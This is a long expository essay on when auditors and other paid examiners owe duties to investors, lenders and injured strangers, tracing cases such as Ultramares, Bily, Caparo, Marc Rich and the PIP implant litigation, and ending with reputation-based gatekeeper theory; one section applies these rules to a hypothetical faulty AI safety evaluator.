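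An investor in the pump maker cannot go into the warehouse and count the pumps. The auditor can, and the investor may lose a good deal of money if the count is wrong. If these facts create the duty, it does not matter who pays the fee or whether the investor has read anything. American law has a similar rule for physical harm, which the California Supreme Court quoted in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*. Someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable to third parties whom it foreseeably endangers, even if only the recipient relied on it. The rule does not cover investors, because their losses are financial.

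Goodin's ground is also the only one of the four that gives a duty to the accountant who stumbles on fraud. *The Stranger Ethic* retells his case of a badly injured man who tells the only passer-by to call an ambulance. The passer-by must call despite never having agreed to help. An accountant who alone knows that a company is inventing sales is in a similar position toward people about to buy its shares. The analyst may be too, if nobody else has noticed the fraud.

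But the businesswoman is vulnerable too. She opened her records to the accountant because she expected them to stay private. *Professional Responsibilities* recounts that when Goodin writes about professionals, he is mainly concerned with how much clients depend on them. His principle therefore supports both speaking and keeping quiet, and the choice between them needs some other basis.

The principle also fits investors unevenly. A retired couple with half their savings in the pump maker depend heavily on its accounts. A pension fund that holds a small stake in the company, alongside stakes in 3,000 others, hardly depends on them, and a hedge fund may know the company better than its auditor does. Applied strictly, the principle would have the auditor worry most about the couple. But the auditor writes one opinion for everybody and may not adjust it to help the people with the most to lose.

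### Taking the job

Voluntary undertaking is the view that people acquire special responsibilities by choosing to. Goodin wrote against it, and *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* describes it as his main rival. Burger's reasoning is close to it. A firm that agrees to audit the pump maker does so freely and knows what the work involves, so it cannot object afterwards that the investors were strangers. It is bound even if nobody reads the opinion. The analyst has not accepted such a job, and the accountant has agreed only to do the tax return.

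This argument holds auditors to whatever duties their role happens to include, but it cannot show that the role should include a duty to the public. In the early American audits that Ostling described, auditors reported to managers, so an auditor who faithfully did the job as it was then understood owed outsiders very little.

If auditors owed only what they had undertaken, or only what they had invited people to rely on, the profession could reduce its duties by describing the job more modestly. According to Wiesen, accountants tried this in 1931. They revised their standard report to discourage readers from relying on it too much, and removed the word "certify" to make clear that they were giving an opinion and not a guarantee. But Carter went on using the word, and Congress put "certified" into both securities acts.

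### Independence and disclosure

One of the SEC's first cases shows how independence differs from accuracy. In 1936 the SEC examined the accountants who had certified the accounts of Cornucopia Gold Mines. Barr reports that one of the accountants' employees did the auditing while serving as the company's comptroller and owning shares in it, and that the accountants' fee included a percentage of the mine's metal sales. Nobody questioned the figures, but the SEC still objected, and it ended the proceedings only after the company filed a certificate from a new, independent accountant.

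Invited reliance explains part of this. The accountants' statement that they had "the usual relationship" with their client was untrue, and it would have reassured readers. If they had instead disclosed the whole arrangement on the first page, nobody would have been deceived, and readers could have discounted the opinion as they would a stock tip from someone who admits to owning the stock. The SEC's rules would still have barred the accountants. The public franchise explains why. In the SEC's words, the Act called for review by "an independent and impartial mind", and a company that hires someone with a stake in its sales has not supplied one, even if it discloses the stake.

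People's vulnerability does not explain why auditors must be independent, because vulnerable people usually want someone on their side. The fact that auditors take on the role voluntarily explains it only in the limited sense that they know independence is part of the job.

Invited reliance explains why the opinion must be candid and state its exceptions plainly, and why an auditor who later discovers that a published opinion was wrong should not leave people relying on it. It does not give the auditor a reason to publish everything they know. An auditor who is satisfied with the pump maker's accounts misleads no one by keeping quiet about its plans for a new factory. Any duty to reveal secrets that the opinion does not cover has to come from vulnerability, but that basis is hard to limit and also protects the client. Voluntary undertaking adds nothing, since it only repeats what the existing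 disclosure rules require.

### Why an auditor is not a trustee

Suppose the pump maker's books value its unsold pumps at $30 million, but they will sell for only $22 million. The auditor insists on the lower figure, the company announces a smaller profit, and its shares fall from $20 to $17, leaving existing shareholders poorer. An adviser loyal to those shareholders would have looked for a lawful way to soften the news. The auditor may not, because anyone who relied on the false figure and bought at $20 would have overpaid. The auditor also may not approve accounts that are too pessimistic, even if the company's bank would find them reassuring.

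The conflicts among investors do not by themselves rule out a fiduciary duty. A trustee often has beneficiaries with opposed interests, such as a widow who receives the income from a fund and children who will later receive the capital, and trust law requires the trustee to treat them even-handedly. But the trustee still takes the family's side against outsiders, and should get the best price when selling the family's land. An auditor has no outsiders to bargain with, because the shareholder, the buyer, the bank and the company are all entitled to the same figure.

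An auditor might be a fiduciary for a purpose, as the trustee of a charity is. The trustee serves a purpose such as the relief of poverty, rather than any particular poor person, and an auditor might similarly serve the cause of accurate accounts. The comparison helps to explain how someone can owe a duty to "the public" without taking instructions from anyone. But a trustee controls the charity's money and decides how to spend it, and an auditor has no comparable control.

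American courts usually decline to call independent auditors fiduciaries, partly because auditors do not control anyone else's affairs. On a common theory of fiduciary duty, the law demands loyalty from people who hold discretionary power over someone else's affairs, such as trustees, company directors and agents. An auditor makes no decisions for the client or for investors. Managers prepare the accounts, and investors decide for themselves whether to buy. Calling the auditor the client's fiduciary would also defeat the point of an audit, because an auditor who owed the client loyalty could not examine it independently. Calling the auditor the investors' fiduciary is difficult because most investors have had no dealings with the auditor and the remedies are severe. A fiduciary who breaks the duty of loyalty may have to give up the profits even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Courts are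 more willing to find a fiduciary duty when an accountant does other work for a client, such as managing money or acting as a trusted personal adviser.

Wiesen notes that the 1933 Securities Act held directors and underwriters to the standard of a "fiduciary" when they checked the parts of a company's filing that no expert had vouched for. This standard governed how carefully they had to check, and did not require them to take the investors' side. A year later, Congress replaced it with the standard of a prudent man managing his own property.

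The term "quasi-fiduciary" has no fixed legal meaning, but it can still describe the duties auditors share with trustees. Both must be independent and candid, and neither may trade for their own profit on what they learn on the job. The client cannot excuse an auditor from independence, because that protection does not belong to the client.

Sommer quotes a former head of the accountants' institute who thought an auditor should be "as mindful of the interests of the stranger" who may rely on the opinion as of those of the paying client. This is a weaker demand than Burger's "ultimate allegiance", though it is closer to how an impartial examiner behaves. An auditor who gives both sides equal regard still cannot negotiate a compromise between them. If the pump maker wants to report $30 million of stock that is worth $22 million, the auditor cannot settle on $26 million.

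## When can people who never hired the auditor sue over a bad audit?

In England and most American states, outsiders can recover their losses from a careless auditor only if the auditor knew who would use its report and for what purpose. Buyers of newly issued securities have a separate claim under American federal law, and a much wider group can sue an auditor who commits fraud. The duty that courts enforce by awarding damages therefore covers far fewer people than Burger's "investing public".

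The pump maker can show how the rules differ. Suppose its auditor carelessly skips a warehouse and gives a clean opinion on accounts that include millions of dollars' worth of pumps that do not exist. The company collapses a year later, and three sets of outsiders lose $47 million between them:

- A bank loses $6 million. Before the audit began, the company told the auditor that this bank would use the accounts to decide whether to lend it $10 million. The auditor and the bank never spoke.
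- A supplier loses $1 million on motors it sold on credit after the company sent it the accounts. The auditor had never heard of the supplier.
- Five thousand people who bought shares after the accounts came out lose $40 million. Of this, $10 million falls on people who bought new shares in a public offering, and $30 million on people who bought existing shares on the stock exchange.

Assume that the false accounts caused all these losses and that the auditor's fee was $1 million.

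The company can sue the auditor for breach of contract, and if it is bankrupt, any money it wins goes to its creditors. But in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court largely barred such suits by companies whose managers committed the fraud. People who never hired the auditor have no contract with it (no "privity"). They have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and a negligence claim succeeds only if the auditor owed them a duty of care.

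### Ultramares and the fear of unlimited liability

Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (New York Court of Appeals, 1931) shaped the debate over when third parties can sue auditors. Fred Stern & Co. borrowed money to import rubber. In early 1924, its auditors certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of about $1.07 million and gave the company 32 numbered copies to show to lenders and others. The company was insolvent. An employee had entered $706,843 of fake sales in the ledger. The 17 invoices for those sales lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers, and the auditors could not say whether they had looked at the invoices.

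Ultramares, a finance company, asked Stern for an audited balance sheet, received one of the copies and began lending to Stern. The auditors did not know Ultramares was involved. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the auditors' negligence.

Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit negligent, but he set the award aside. He feared that one "thoughtless slip or blunder" could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The pump maker's auditor, for example, missed one warehouse on a $1 million job, and outsiders lost $47 million, a loss it could not have estimated when it set its fee.

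Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo had allowed a buyer of beans to sue public weighers whom the seller had hired. The weighers had sent the buyer a certificate with the wrong weight, and the buyer had overpaid. Cardozo explained in the Stern case that informing the buyer was the "end and aim" of the weighing, whereas Stern's audit was mainly for Stern's own use and only incidentally for others who might see it.

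Cardozo also doubted that a businessman who receives an audit certificate without paying for it would expect more than honesty. He wrote that public accountants are public only in the sense that anyone can hire them. This is hard to reconcile with Burger's later description of the auditor as a "public watchdog", though Burger's ruling left the state law of negligence unchanged.

Cardozo ruled that dishonest auditors could still be liable. Auditors commit fraud if they give an opinion they don't genuinely believe, and very gross carelessness can be evidence that they didn't believe it. He ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

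### New York's near-privity test

The pump maker's bank has a better case than Ultramares had, because the auditor knew about the bank and the loan. In New York it would probably still lose. The New York Court of Appeals' *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co* (1985) laid down three conditions for a non-client to sue over a negligent audit:

1. The auditor knew that the accounts would serve a particular purpose.
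2. The auditor knew of a particular party that was meant to rely on them for that purpose.
3. The auditor did something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party's reliance.

Under the near-privity rule, people who never hired the auditor can sue only if their relationship with the auditor came close to a contract. The judges decided two cases together. In the first, Credit Alliance had refused to lend more to a company without seeing audited accounts, and alleged that the auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew it was receiving them. Credit Alliance lost because Andersen had never dealt with it and nobody alleged that the company had hired Andersen with those loans in mind. In the second, European American Bank could sue because it had met its borrower's auditors throughout the loan, and they had personally vouched for the borrower's inventory and unpaid customer bills.

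New York courts have applied the third condition strictly. In *Sec. Pac. v. Peat Marwick*, the New York Court of Appeals ruled against a lender that claimed losses of at least $8 million, even though the lender had telephoned the auditor. In *Carter v Carlis*, the plaintiffs had paid some of the auditor's fees directly, but that was not enough because they and the auditor had not communicated. So the pump maker's bank gets nothing, though it could have recovered $6 million if the auditor had met its staff to discuss the loan. The rule gives auditors a reason to avoid talking to lenders they know will use their work.

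### The known user under section 552

Most American courts that have considered the question take a middle position. They follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law written by judges, lawyers and scholars at the American Law Institute. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the California Supreme Court counted at least 17 state and federal decisions that endorsed section 552, and at least nine states with rules like New York's.

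Under section 552, an auditor or anyone else who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable only to a limited group of readers. The supplier must have intended the information to guide that group, or known that the client intended it to. The reader's loss must arise from a transaction the supplier knew about or one substantially like it, and the reader must have been justified in relying on the information. The reader need not have had any contact with the auditor.

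The Restatement's illustrations show which lenders can sue. An auditor who knows that the client wants a $50,000 bank loan is liable to the lender even if nobody names the bank, or if the client names one bank and borrows from another. But if the client says that only one bank will see the report, other lenders cannot sue. A bank also cannot sue if it relies on a routine annual audit carried out for no stated purpose, even though every auditor knows that banks use such audits.

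These distinctions reflect what the auditor needs to know to judge its risk. The size and type of a loan affect that risk much more than the lender's name does. An auditor who hears about a $10 million loan can do more work, charge more or turn the job down. The pump maker's bank therefore recovers its $6 million, while the supplier and the share buyers recover nothing.

### New Jersey's wider rule and its repeal

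The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). The Rosenblums had sold their businesses to Giant Stores, a retailer, in exchange for shares. Giant's audited accounts were fraudulent, and the shares proved worthless. The court held that an auditor owes a duty to anyone who receives the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose and relies on them for that purpose, provided the auditor should reasonably have foreseen that they would receive them. A Cornell law review note, *Rosenblum, Inc v Adler*, describes this as the first American ruling to make accountants liable in negligence to such people.

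The New Jersey judges thought auditors had become independent evaluators for outsiders and could insure themselves against claims and pass on the cost. They also expected liability to make audits more careful. Under their rule, the pump maker's supplier would recover its $1 million and the bank would recover its $6 million.

Most of the share buyers would still recover nothing, because they did not get the accounts from the company for a business purpose. They might have seen them through a broker, or not at all. The California Supreme Court later pointed out that a reader who gets a report from a stockbroker is just as foreseeable as one who gets it from the company. It suspected that the New Jersey judges shared Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability but had not explained why they set the limit where they did.

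The New Jersey Legislature's *The Privity Law* (1995) replaced the rule with one close to New York's. A non-client must now show that the client identified them to the accountant in connection with a specified transaction, that the accountant knew they would rely on the work, and that the accountant directly expressed this understanding to them. A bank can also sue if the accountant acknowledged the bank's reliance in writing. The state's society of accountants, which publishes the law with a commentary, writes that it spent "countless hours and considerable resources on lobbyists" to get the law passed.

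According to the law firm newsletter Gibbons Law Alert, New Jersey's highest court has read the statute strictly. An accountant who learns of the outsider's plans only partway through an audit is not liable on that basis. The pump maker's auditor knew about the bank from the start, but never told the bank it understood that the bank was relying on the audit. All three sets of claimants would lose in New Jersey today.

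### Bily and the investors who could look after themselves

The defendant in *Bily* was Arthur Young, the firm that had fought the IRS in 1984. It audited Osborne Computer, which made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. In February 1983 the firm gave a clean opinion on accounts showing a $69,000 profit. Its partner delivered 100 printed copies of the opinion to Osborne, which was bankrupt by September.

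The investors' expert found more than 40 faults in the audit and thought the profit was actually a loss of more than $3 million. A senior member of the audit team had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended writing to Osborne's directors about weaknesses in its accounting controls, but superiors did not send the letter. The jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence.

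The California Supreme Court quoted Burger's watchdog passage in full but reversed the award. It held that only the client can sue over carelessness in the audit itself. People whom the auditor intended to influence in a particular transaction, as defined by section 552, can sue for negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. To recover, they must prove that they relied on something false in the report, however bad the audit was.

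Chief Justice Lucas gave three reasons. The first was that an auditor's liability could be out of proportion to its fault. Managers prepare the accounts and control who sees them, but when a company fails, the auditor is often the only solvent party left to sue. The Osborne investors also had reasons to invest besides the audit, such as the company's rapid growth and the prospect of a quick profit when it went public.

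Lucas also thought that lenders and investors could protect themselves by demanding better terms, checking the figures, or commissioning their own audit. This is persuasive for the pump maker's bank, but much less so for someone who buys $2,000 of shares through a broker. Lucas replied that readers who understand an audit report should know its limits, and that readers who do not understand it have no reasonable basis for relying on it. But people often rely on experts, as patients rely on doctors, because they cannot do the expert's work. Justice Kennard noted in dissent that commissioning an audit takes far more business skill than understanding a clean opinion.

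Lucas's last reason was that he doubted wider liability would improve audits. Auditors might instead avoid young companies that are likely to fail. He had no data for this, but noted that the other side had none either. He refused to consider industry surveys that the accountants' society had submitted. Kennard would have kept auditors liable to all foreseeable users until someone showed that this liability was driving auditors away, and would then have left the remedy to the legislature.

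Another paragraph of Section 552 seems to suit a public watchdog better. It makes anyone under a public duty to supply information liable to the whole class of people the duty protects. Lucas adopted only the paragraph about known users and declined to endorse the rest. He also left open whether outsiders might have the rights of a client when an audit contract expressly names them as beneficiaries.

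### Caparo and the purpose of an audit

English judges reached a similar result by asking what an audit is for. Caparo Industries bought shares in Fidelity, a listed company, shortly before and after Fidelity published its 1984 accounts, and then took it over. Caparo sued the auditors, Touche Ross, alleging that the accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000.

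In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that Touche Ross, Fidelity's auditor, owed no duty to Caparo when it bought Fidelity shares, either as an outsider or as an existing shareholder buying more. Parliament required audits so that shareholders as a body could supervise the company at general meetings, not so that individuals could decide which shares to buy. The auditors could foresee that a bidder might use the accounts, especially since Fidelity was an obvious takeover target, but foreseeability alone did not create a duty.

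Lord Bridge reviewed the successful claims over careless advice. In each, the adviser knew what transaction the claimant had in mind, that the advice would reach the claimant, and that the claimant would very probably rely on it. He thought a duty to everyone would let anyone take advantage of the adviser's expertise. In England, the pump maker's bank would recover unless the auditor had effectively disclaimed responsibility, but the supplier and the share buyers would not.

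A person can sometimes rely on a report without reading it. In *Harris v. Wyre Forest District Council*, which Lord Bridge discussed, a local authority had its own employee value a house before offering the buyer a mortgage. The buyer never saw the valuation, but correctly inferred from the offer that a professional had found the house worth at least the loan. The valuer owed the buyer a duty. However, the valuer knew of one buyer making one purchase, while the auditor of a listed company has thousands of unknown investors.

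### What federal securities law adds

American investors have a stronger claim when they buy newly issued securities. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue an auditor who agreed to let a company use its opinion in a registration statement, the document a company files before a public offering. According to the California Supreme Court's summary, buyers must show that the audited accounts contained a material misstatement, but not that the auditor was careless. To avoid liability, the auditor has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation and reasonably believed the accounts. Buyers usually don't have to prove that they read the accounts.

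Congress addressed Cardozo's fear by limiting the damages instead of the number of claimants. Buyers can recover only what they lost, counting from a price no higher than the offering price, and their total recovery cannot exceed the value of the offering. An auditor therefore knows the maximum before it signs. The pump maker's auditor skipped a warehouse, so it would struggle to show that it had investigated reasonably. People who bought the new shares can therefore recover their $10 million from the auditor, even if the company cannot pay anything.

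The $30 million lost on the stock exchange is harder to recover. Section 11 covers only shares that buyers can trace to the registration statement, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Other buyers usually sue for fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that they must prove the auditor intended to deceive, manipulate or defraud.

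The customers in that case had given money to the president of a small Chicago brokerage for special accounts that did not exist. He hid the scheme partly by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers argued that the brokerage's auditor should have discovered the mail rule and asked about it, but they accused it only of negligence, and they lost. The Supreme Court left open whether recklessness would be enough. Lower courts have since accepted recklessness, though they define it as something much worse than ordinary carelessness.

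A careless auditor therefore owes nothing under section 10(b), but an auditor who knew that the pumps were missing could be liable for the whole $30 million. An auditor who was reckless but did not knowingly break the law would usually pay only a share of the damages that matches its share of the blame, for example $6 million if a jury found it 20 per cent responsible. Courts generally presume that people who buy in an efficient market rely on the market price, so the buyers would not have to show that they read the audit opinion.

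In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court narrowed these claims further. It held, by five votes to four, that private investors cannot use section 10(b) to sue someone who only helps with another party's fraud. Central Bank was the trustee for bonds that a local authority had issued to pay for a property development. It had reason to doubt the value of the land securing the bonds, but agreed to delay an independent review until after a new issue. The authority then defaulted. Under the ruling, an auditor who knowingly signs a false opinion is still liable, because the opinion is the auditor's own statement. But investors may be unable to sue an auditor who discovers a fraud and helps managers hide it without making any statement to investors. In 1995 Congress gave the SEC, but not investors, the power to pursue people who help with a fraud.

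For a careless but honest audit, the pump maker's outsiders recover the following from the auditor.

| Rule | Bank (lost $6 million) | Supplier (lost $1 million) | Share buyers (lost $40 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, near-privity | Nothing, since the auditor never dealt with it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Section 552, including California | $6 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| New Jersey, 1983 to 1995 | $6 million | $1 million | Nothing, except for any who got the accounts from the company for a business purpose |
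| New Jersey since 1995 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| England | $6 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Section 11, throughout the US | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million, for the new shares |
| Section 10(b), throughout the US | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In California, for example, the auditor would pay $16 million of the $47 million, and in New York it would pay $10 million. In both states, the supplier and the people who bought on the stock exchange would get nothing from the auditor.

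### Why physical injury is different

Courts are much readier to find a duty when carelessness injures someone than when it only loses them money. *Bily* repeats a standard example of a careless driver whose crash blocks a bridge. The driver has to compensate the people hurt in the crash, but not the thousands who lose business because they cannot cross. A Massachusetts ruling reproduced in *B. Economic Harm*, a text on a Harvard website, makes the same distinction for professionals. Ordinary tort principles apply when their carelessness injures an outsider, but narrower ones apply when the outsider only loses money.

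One reason is that financial losses spread more easily than injuries. Another is that some financial losses are transfers from one person to another. When an investor overpays for the pump maker's shares on the stock exchange, the seller gains what the buyer loses, but nobody gains when a pump explodes and breaks a farmworker's arm.

Section 324A of the same Restatement covers people who undertake to protect others. It applies to someone who agrees to perform a service for a client, with or without pay, and should recognise that third parties need the service for their protection. If the service is careless and a third party or their property suffers physical harm, the provider can be liable in any one of three situations:

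- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party.
- The harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the service.

Suppose the pump maker hires a laboratory to test a new pressure valve. The laboratory misreads its gauges and approves the valve, so the company cancels its own tests. A pump then bursts and injures the farmworker. The farmworker can sue the laboratory without ever having heard of it, because the company relied on its approval. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware used section 324A to let a similar claim proceed against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved a fire extinguisher that exploded.

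The section has limits. Many courts hold that an inspector who overlooks an existing defect has not increased the risk, because the defect would have been there anyway. Many also hold that an inspector takes over a client's duty only by replacing the client's own safety work, not by adding to it. If the pump maker had kept testing the valves itself and ignored the laboratory's results, the farmworker's claim would be weak.

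Judges can treat financial loss and physical injury differently. In 1995, New Jersey's legislature restricted claims against accountants. A year later, the state's highest court held in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* that the association, which set safety standards for blood banks and inspected them, owed a duty to a man who had contracted HIV from a transfusion, even though he had no contract with it.

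### Ships, aircraft and breast implants

English law has no exact equivalent of section 324A, but its judges have faced the same question. A classification society is a private body that shipowners pay to inspect their ships, and a ship without its approval can hardly get affordable insurance or customers. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying lead and zinc from South America, developed cracks in its hull. A surveyor for the Japanese society NKK first recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, which would have required unloading the cargo. The owners objected, the surveyor accepted temporary repairs, and the ship sank a week after it sailed.

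The owners of the cargo, which was worth more than $6 million, recovered about $500,000 from the shipowners, whose liability the law limited. They sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and had caused physical damage he should have foreseen. It still held, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty.

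In *Marc Rich*, Lord Steyn, for the majority, thought that liability would upset the international rules dividing losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and add a wasteful extra layer of insurance. He also gave weight to NKK's role as a non-profit working for safety at sea, and thought it might become defensive if it feared lawsuits. Lord Lloyd dissented, noting that hospitals are also non-profits and are liable for their carelessness. He was sceptical of NKK's suggestion that it might not survive such claims. He also objected that nobody had produced evidence about the cost of insurance, which is a strong reply to the majority's predictions about the market. But both sides in the case were businesses that could insure the cargo, and the sinking killed nobody.

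Three years later, in *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal considered a claim by a passenger injured when a light aircraft crashed. The owner had built it from a kit and fitted a different gearbox without a matching propeller, but an inspector for the Popular Flying Association had certified the aircraft as fit to fly. The judges held that the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. They treated *Marc Rich* as a case about commercial property and saw no good reason to deny an injured person ordinary protection. The passenger did not need to have read the certificate, because the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without it.

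The litigation over PIP breast implants tested this reasoning on a much larger scale. PIP, a French manufacturer, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. European law required PIP to have its quality controls approved by a notified body, a private certifier that the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010.

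TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check procedures and documents, not the implants. Auditors accused of missing a fraud argue much the same. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, replied that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all necessary steps. The court left each country to decide when patients can claim damages.

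Schmitt lost in Germany that year, but in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in another PIP case that the rules on certification protect patients and that a certifier who breaks them can be liable. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had broken them. In France, a court in Toulon found the firm liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the country's highest civil court set that decision aside in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, which meant that some of the women who had sued could receive compensation.

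### People who never read the evaluator's report

When an AI evaluator's mistake can get people hurt, the evaluator is more like TÜV Rheinland than the pump maker's auditor. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to check whether a model refuses to help people make a nerve agent, but a fault in the evaluator's software records dangerous answers as refusals. The developer trusts the result, cancels its own tests and releases the model, and someone uses it to carry out an attack.

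The victims have no claim under section 552 or *Caparo*, because they were not deciding whether to lend or invest, and most had never heard of the evaluator. Section 324A avoids this problem because the developer's reliance on the evaluator can be enough. Section 324A also fits the purpose of the test, which was to protect strangers from this sort of attack. The evaluator could not easily escape liability by blaming the attacker, because courts are reluctant to excuse people for failing to guard against a crime when preventing it was their job.

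The victims would still have to prove that a careful test would have changed what happened. If the developer would have released the model anyway, or had kept running its own tests and relied on those, the evaluator's mistake may have made no difference. If the model instead helped thieves empty bank accounts, the losses would be financial, and the narrower rules for auditors would apply.

The kind of liability Cardozo feared could also arise. A single missed danger might injure thousands of people, and a small non-profit evaluator could pay only a tiny fraction of the damages. The evaluator could make some of the arguments that succeeded for NKK, including that it works for the public's safety and that the developer decides whether to release the model. *Perrett* suggests that English judges would give these arguments less weight when people are injured, but that case involved only one passenger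 in a two-seat aircraft.

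## Why would someone paid by a company refuse to approve its conduct?

If the pump maker's auditor approves false accounts, it risks losing its reputation as well as being sued. Companies buy its opinion because lenders and investors believe it, and if lenders and investors no longer did, companies would have little reason to buy it. Since the 1980s, lawyers and economists have argued about whether the fear of losing a reputation is enough to keep a paid examiner honest.

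### Renting a good name

The theory goes back to *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984), in which the law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman asked how share prices come to reflect information that is expensive to collect and check. A company selling shares for the first time knows far more about itself than buyers do, and buyers know it has reason to exaggerate. It could earn their trust by telling the truth for years, but it needs the money now and may never sell shares again. An investment bank that sells shares for many companies already has a reputation with buyers, so the company pays the bank to vouch for it.

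The law professor Frank Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), gives the example of a bank that tells buyers a security is worth $50 when it knows the true figure is $25. The buyers may believe this once, but when they discover the truth they will discount what the bank says next. If the bank earns $5 from the lie, it profits only if the future fees it loses are worth less than $5 today.

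Gilson and Kraakman recognized that concern for reputation does not always keep a firm honest. A firm about to leave the business has little future income to lose, and a firm can also build a good name in order to exploit it in one large deception. In a line Partnoy quotes, they wrote that "the gains from opportunism may well exceed the costs of lost reputation".

### When to make a third party responsible

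Two years later, in *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who neither led misconduct nor gained most from it, but might have prevented it. He focused on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, and called their legal responsibility gatekeeper liability. A gatekeeper is someone whose approval or help a wrongdoer needs. The pump maker's auditor is a gatekeeper because the company cannot sell shares to the public without an auditor's opinion.

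A gatekeeper only has to refuse, whereas a whistleblower reports the wrongdoer to someone else. Kraakman noted that compulsory whistleblowing would harm suspected wrongdoers much more than refusal does. The difference matters to investors because an auditor who resigns without saying why withholds its approval but may tell them very little.

Kraakman thought that gatekeeper liability was likely to work only under four conditions:

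1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers do not already have enough private reason to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could hire.
4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Accounting fraud often meets the first condition. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and managers who expect the company to fail anyway have little reason to fear that it will be fined. Scholars disagree about the second condition. Victor Goldberg argued in 1988 that reputation already gives auditors enough reason to look for fraud, so outsiders do not need a right to sue them.

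Auditing meets the third condition only partly, because the pump maker must have an auditor but can look for one who is easier to please. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how well the managers hide the fraud. Partnoy describes an indictment of managers at Aurora Foods, who allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling accounting software and creating a second set of books. He thought any gatekeeper would have found this very costly to uncover, so making auditors pay for such frauds would achieve little.

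### The arithmetic of a false approval

Whether reputation is enough depends on four quantities. Let *G* be what the auditor gains by approving accounts it knows to be false, *p* the chance of exposure, *R* the profit it would lose from other clients after exposure, and *D* the damages and fines it would pay. An auditor who cared only about money would approve the accounts if

*G* > *p* × (*R* + *D*).

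Suppose the pump maker threatens to leave unless its auditor ignores the missing pumps. The auditor makes $300,000 a year in profit from the company and expects to keep it as a client for ten years, so *G* is $3 million. The auditor's other clients are equally profitable, and it would lose half of them if it were exposed. Because knowingly approving false accounts is fraud, it would also owe $40 million in damages, most of the $47 million that outsiders lose.

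| Other clients | Chance of exposure | Lost profit (*R*) | Damages (*D*) | Expected cost | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | $300 million | $40 million | $17 million | Refuse |
| 10 | 5% | $15 million | $40 million | $2.75 million | Approve |
| 10 | 10% | $15 million | $40 million | $5.5 million | Refuse |
| 200 | 0.5% | $300 million | $40 million | $1.7 million | Approve |

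With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the large firm refuses and the small one approves. The small firm probably could not pay $40 million in damages, so the threat of them would deter it even less than the table shows. But size does not help when exposure is very unlikely. At a 0.5 per cent chance, the large firm approves too.

The result also depends on how many clients leave. If the large firm lost only ten of its 200 other clients after exposure, the expected cost in the first row would fall from $17 million to $3.5 million, barely more than the gain. Some large firms have kept important clients after scandals. KPMG paid a record fine over tax shelters in 2005, yet Citigroup and the US Treasury still used it as their auditor, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?*. Only four very large firms are left, so a multinational that wants to punish its auditor has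 few alternatives.

Partnoy adds two complications. First, investors who lose money can seldom be sure that a gatekeeper misled them, because share prices fall for many reasons. Second, the auditor keeps the client now and loses its reputation later. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a loss of $1 million in ten years is equivalent to about $740,000 today, but at 10 per cent it is only about $390,000. A firm short of money may therefore care less about its reputation.

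### Easterbrook's argument and Enron

The theory entered American case law as a reason to dismiss a suit against an auditor. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, nearly collapsed in the 1980s, and its shareholders lost most of the value of their stock. Some of them accused its auditor of helping to conceal its bad loans. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, Judge Frank Easterbrook (1990) found that they had not alleged enough to support a claim of fraud. He reasoned that an accountant's most valuable asset is a reputation for honesty. The fees for two years of audits were far less than what the firm would lose if people thought it covered up fraud. Its partners would have shared none of the profits from a fraud but borne much of the loss, so joining in would have been irrational.

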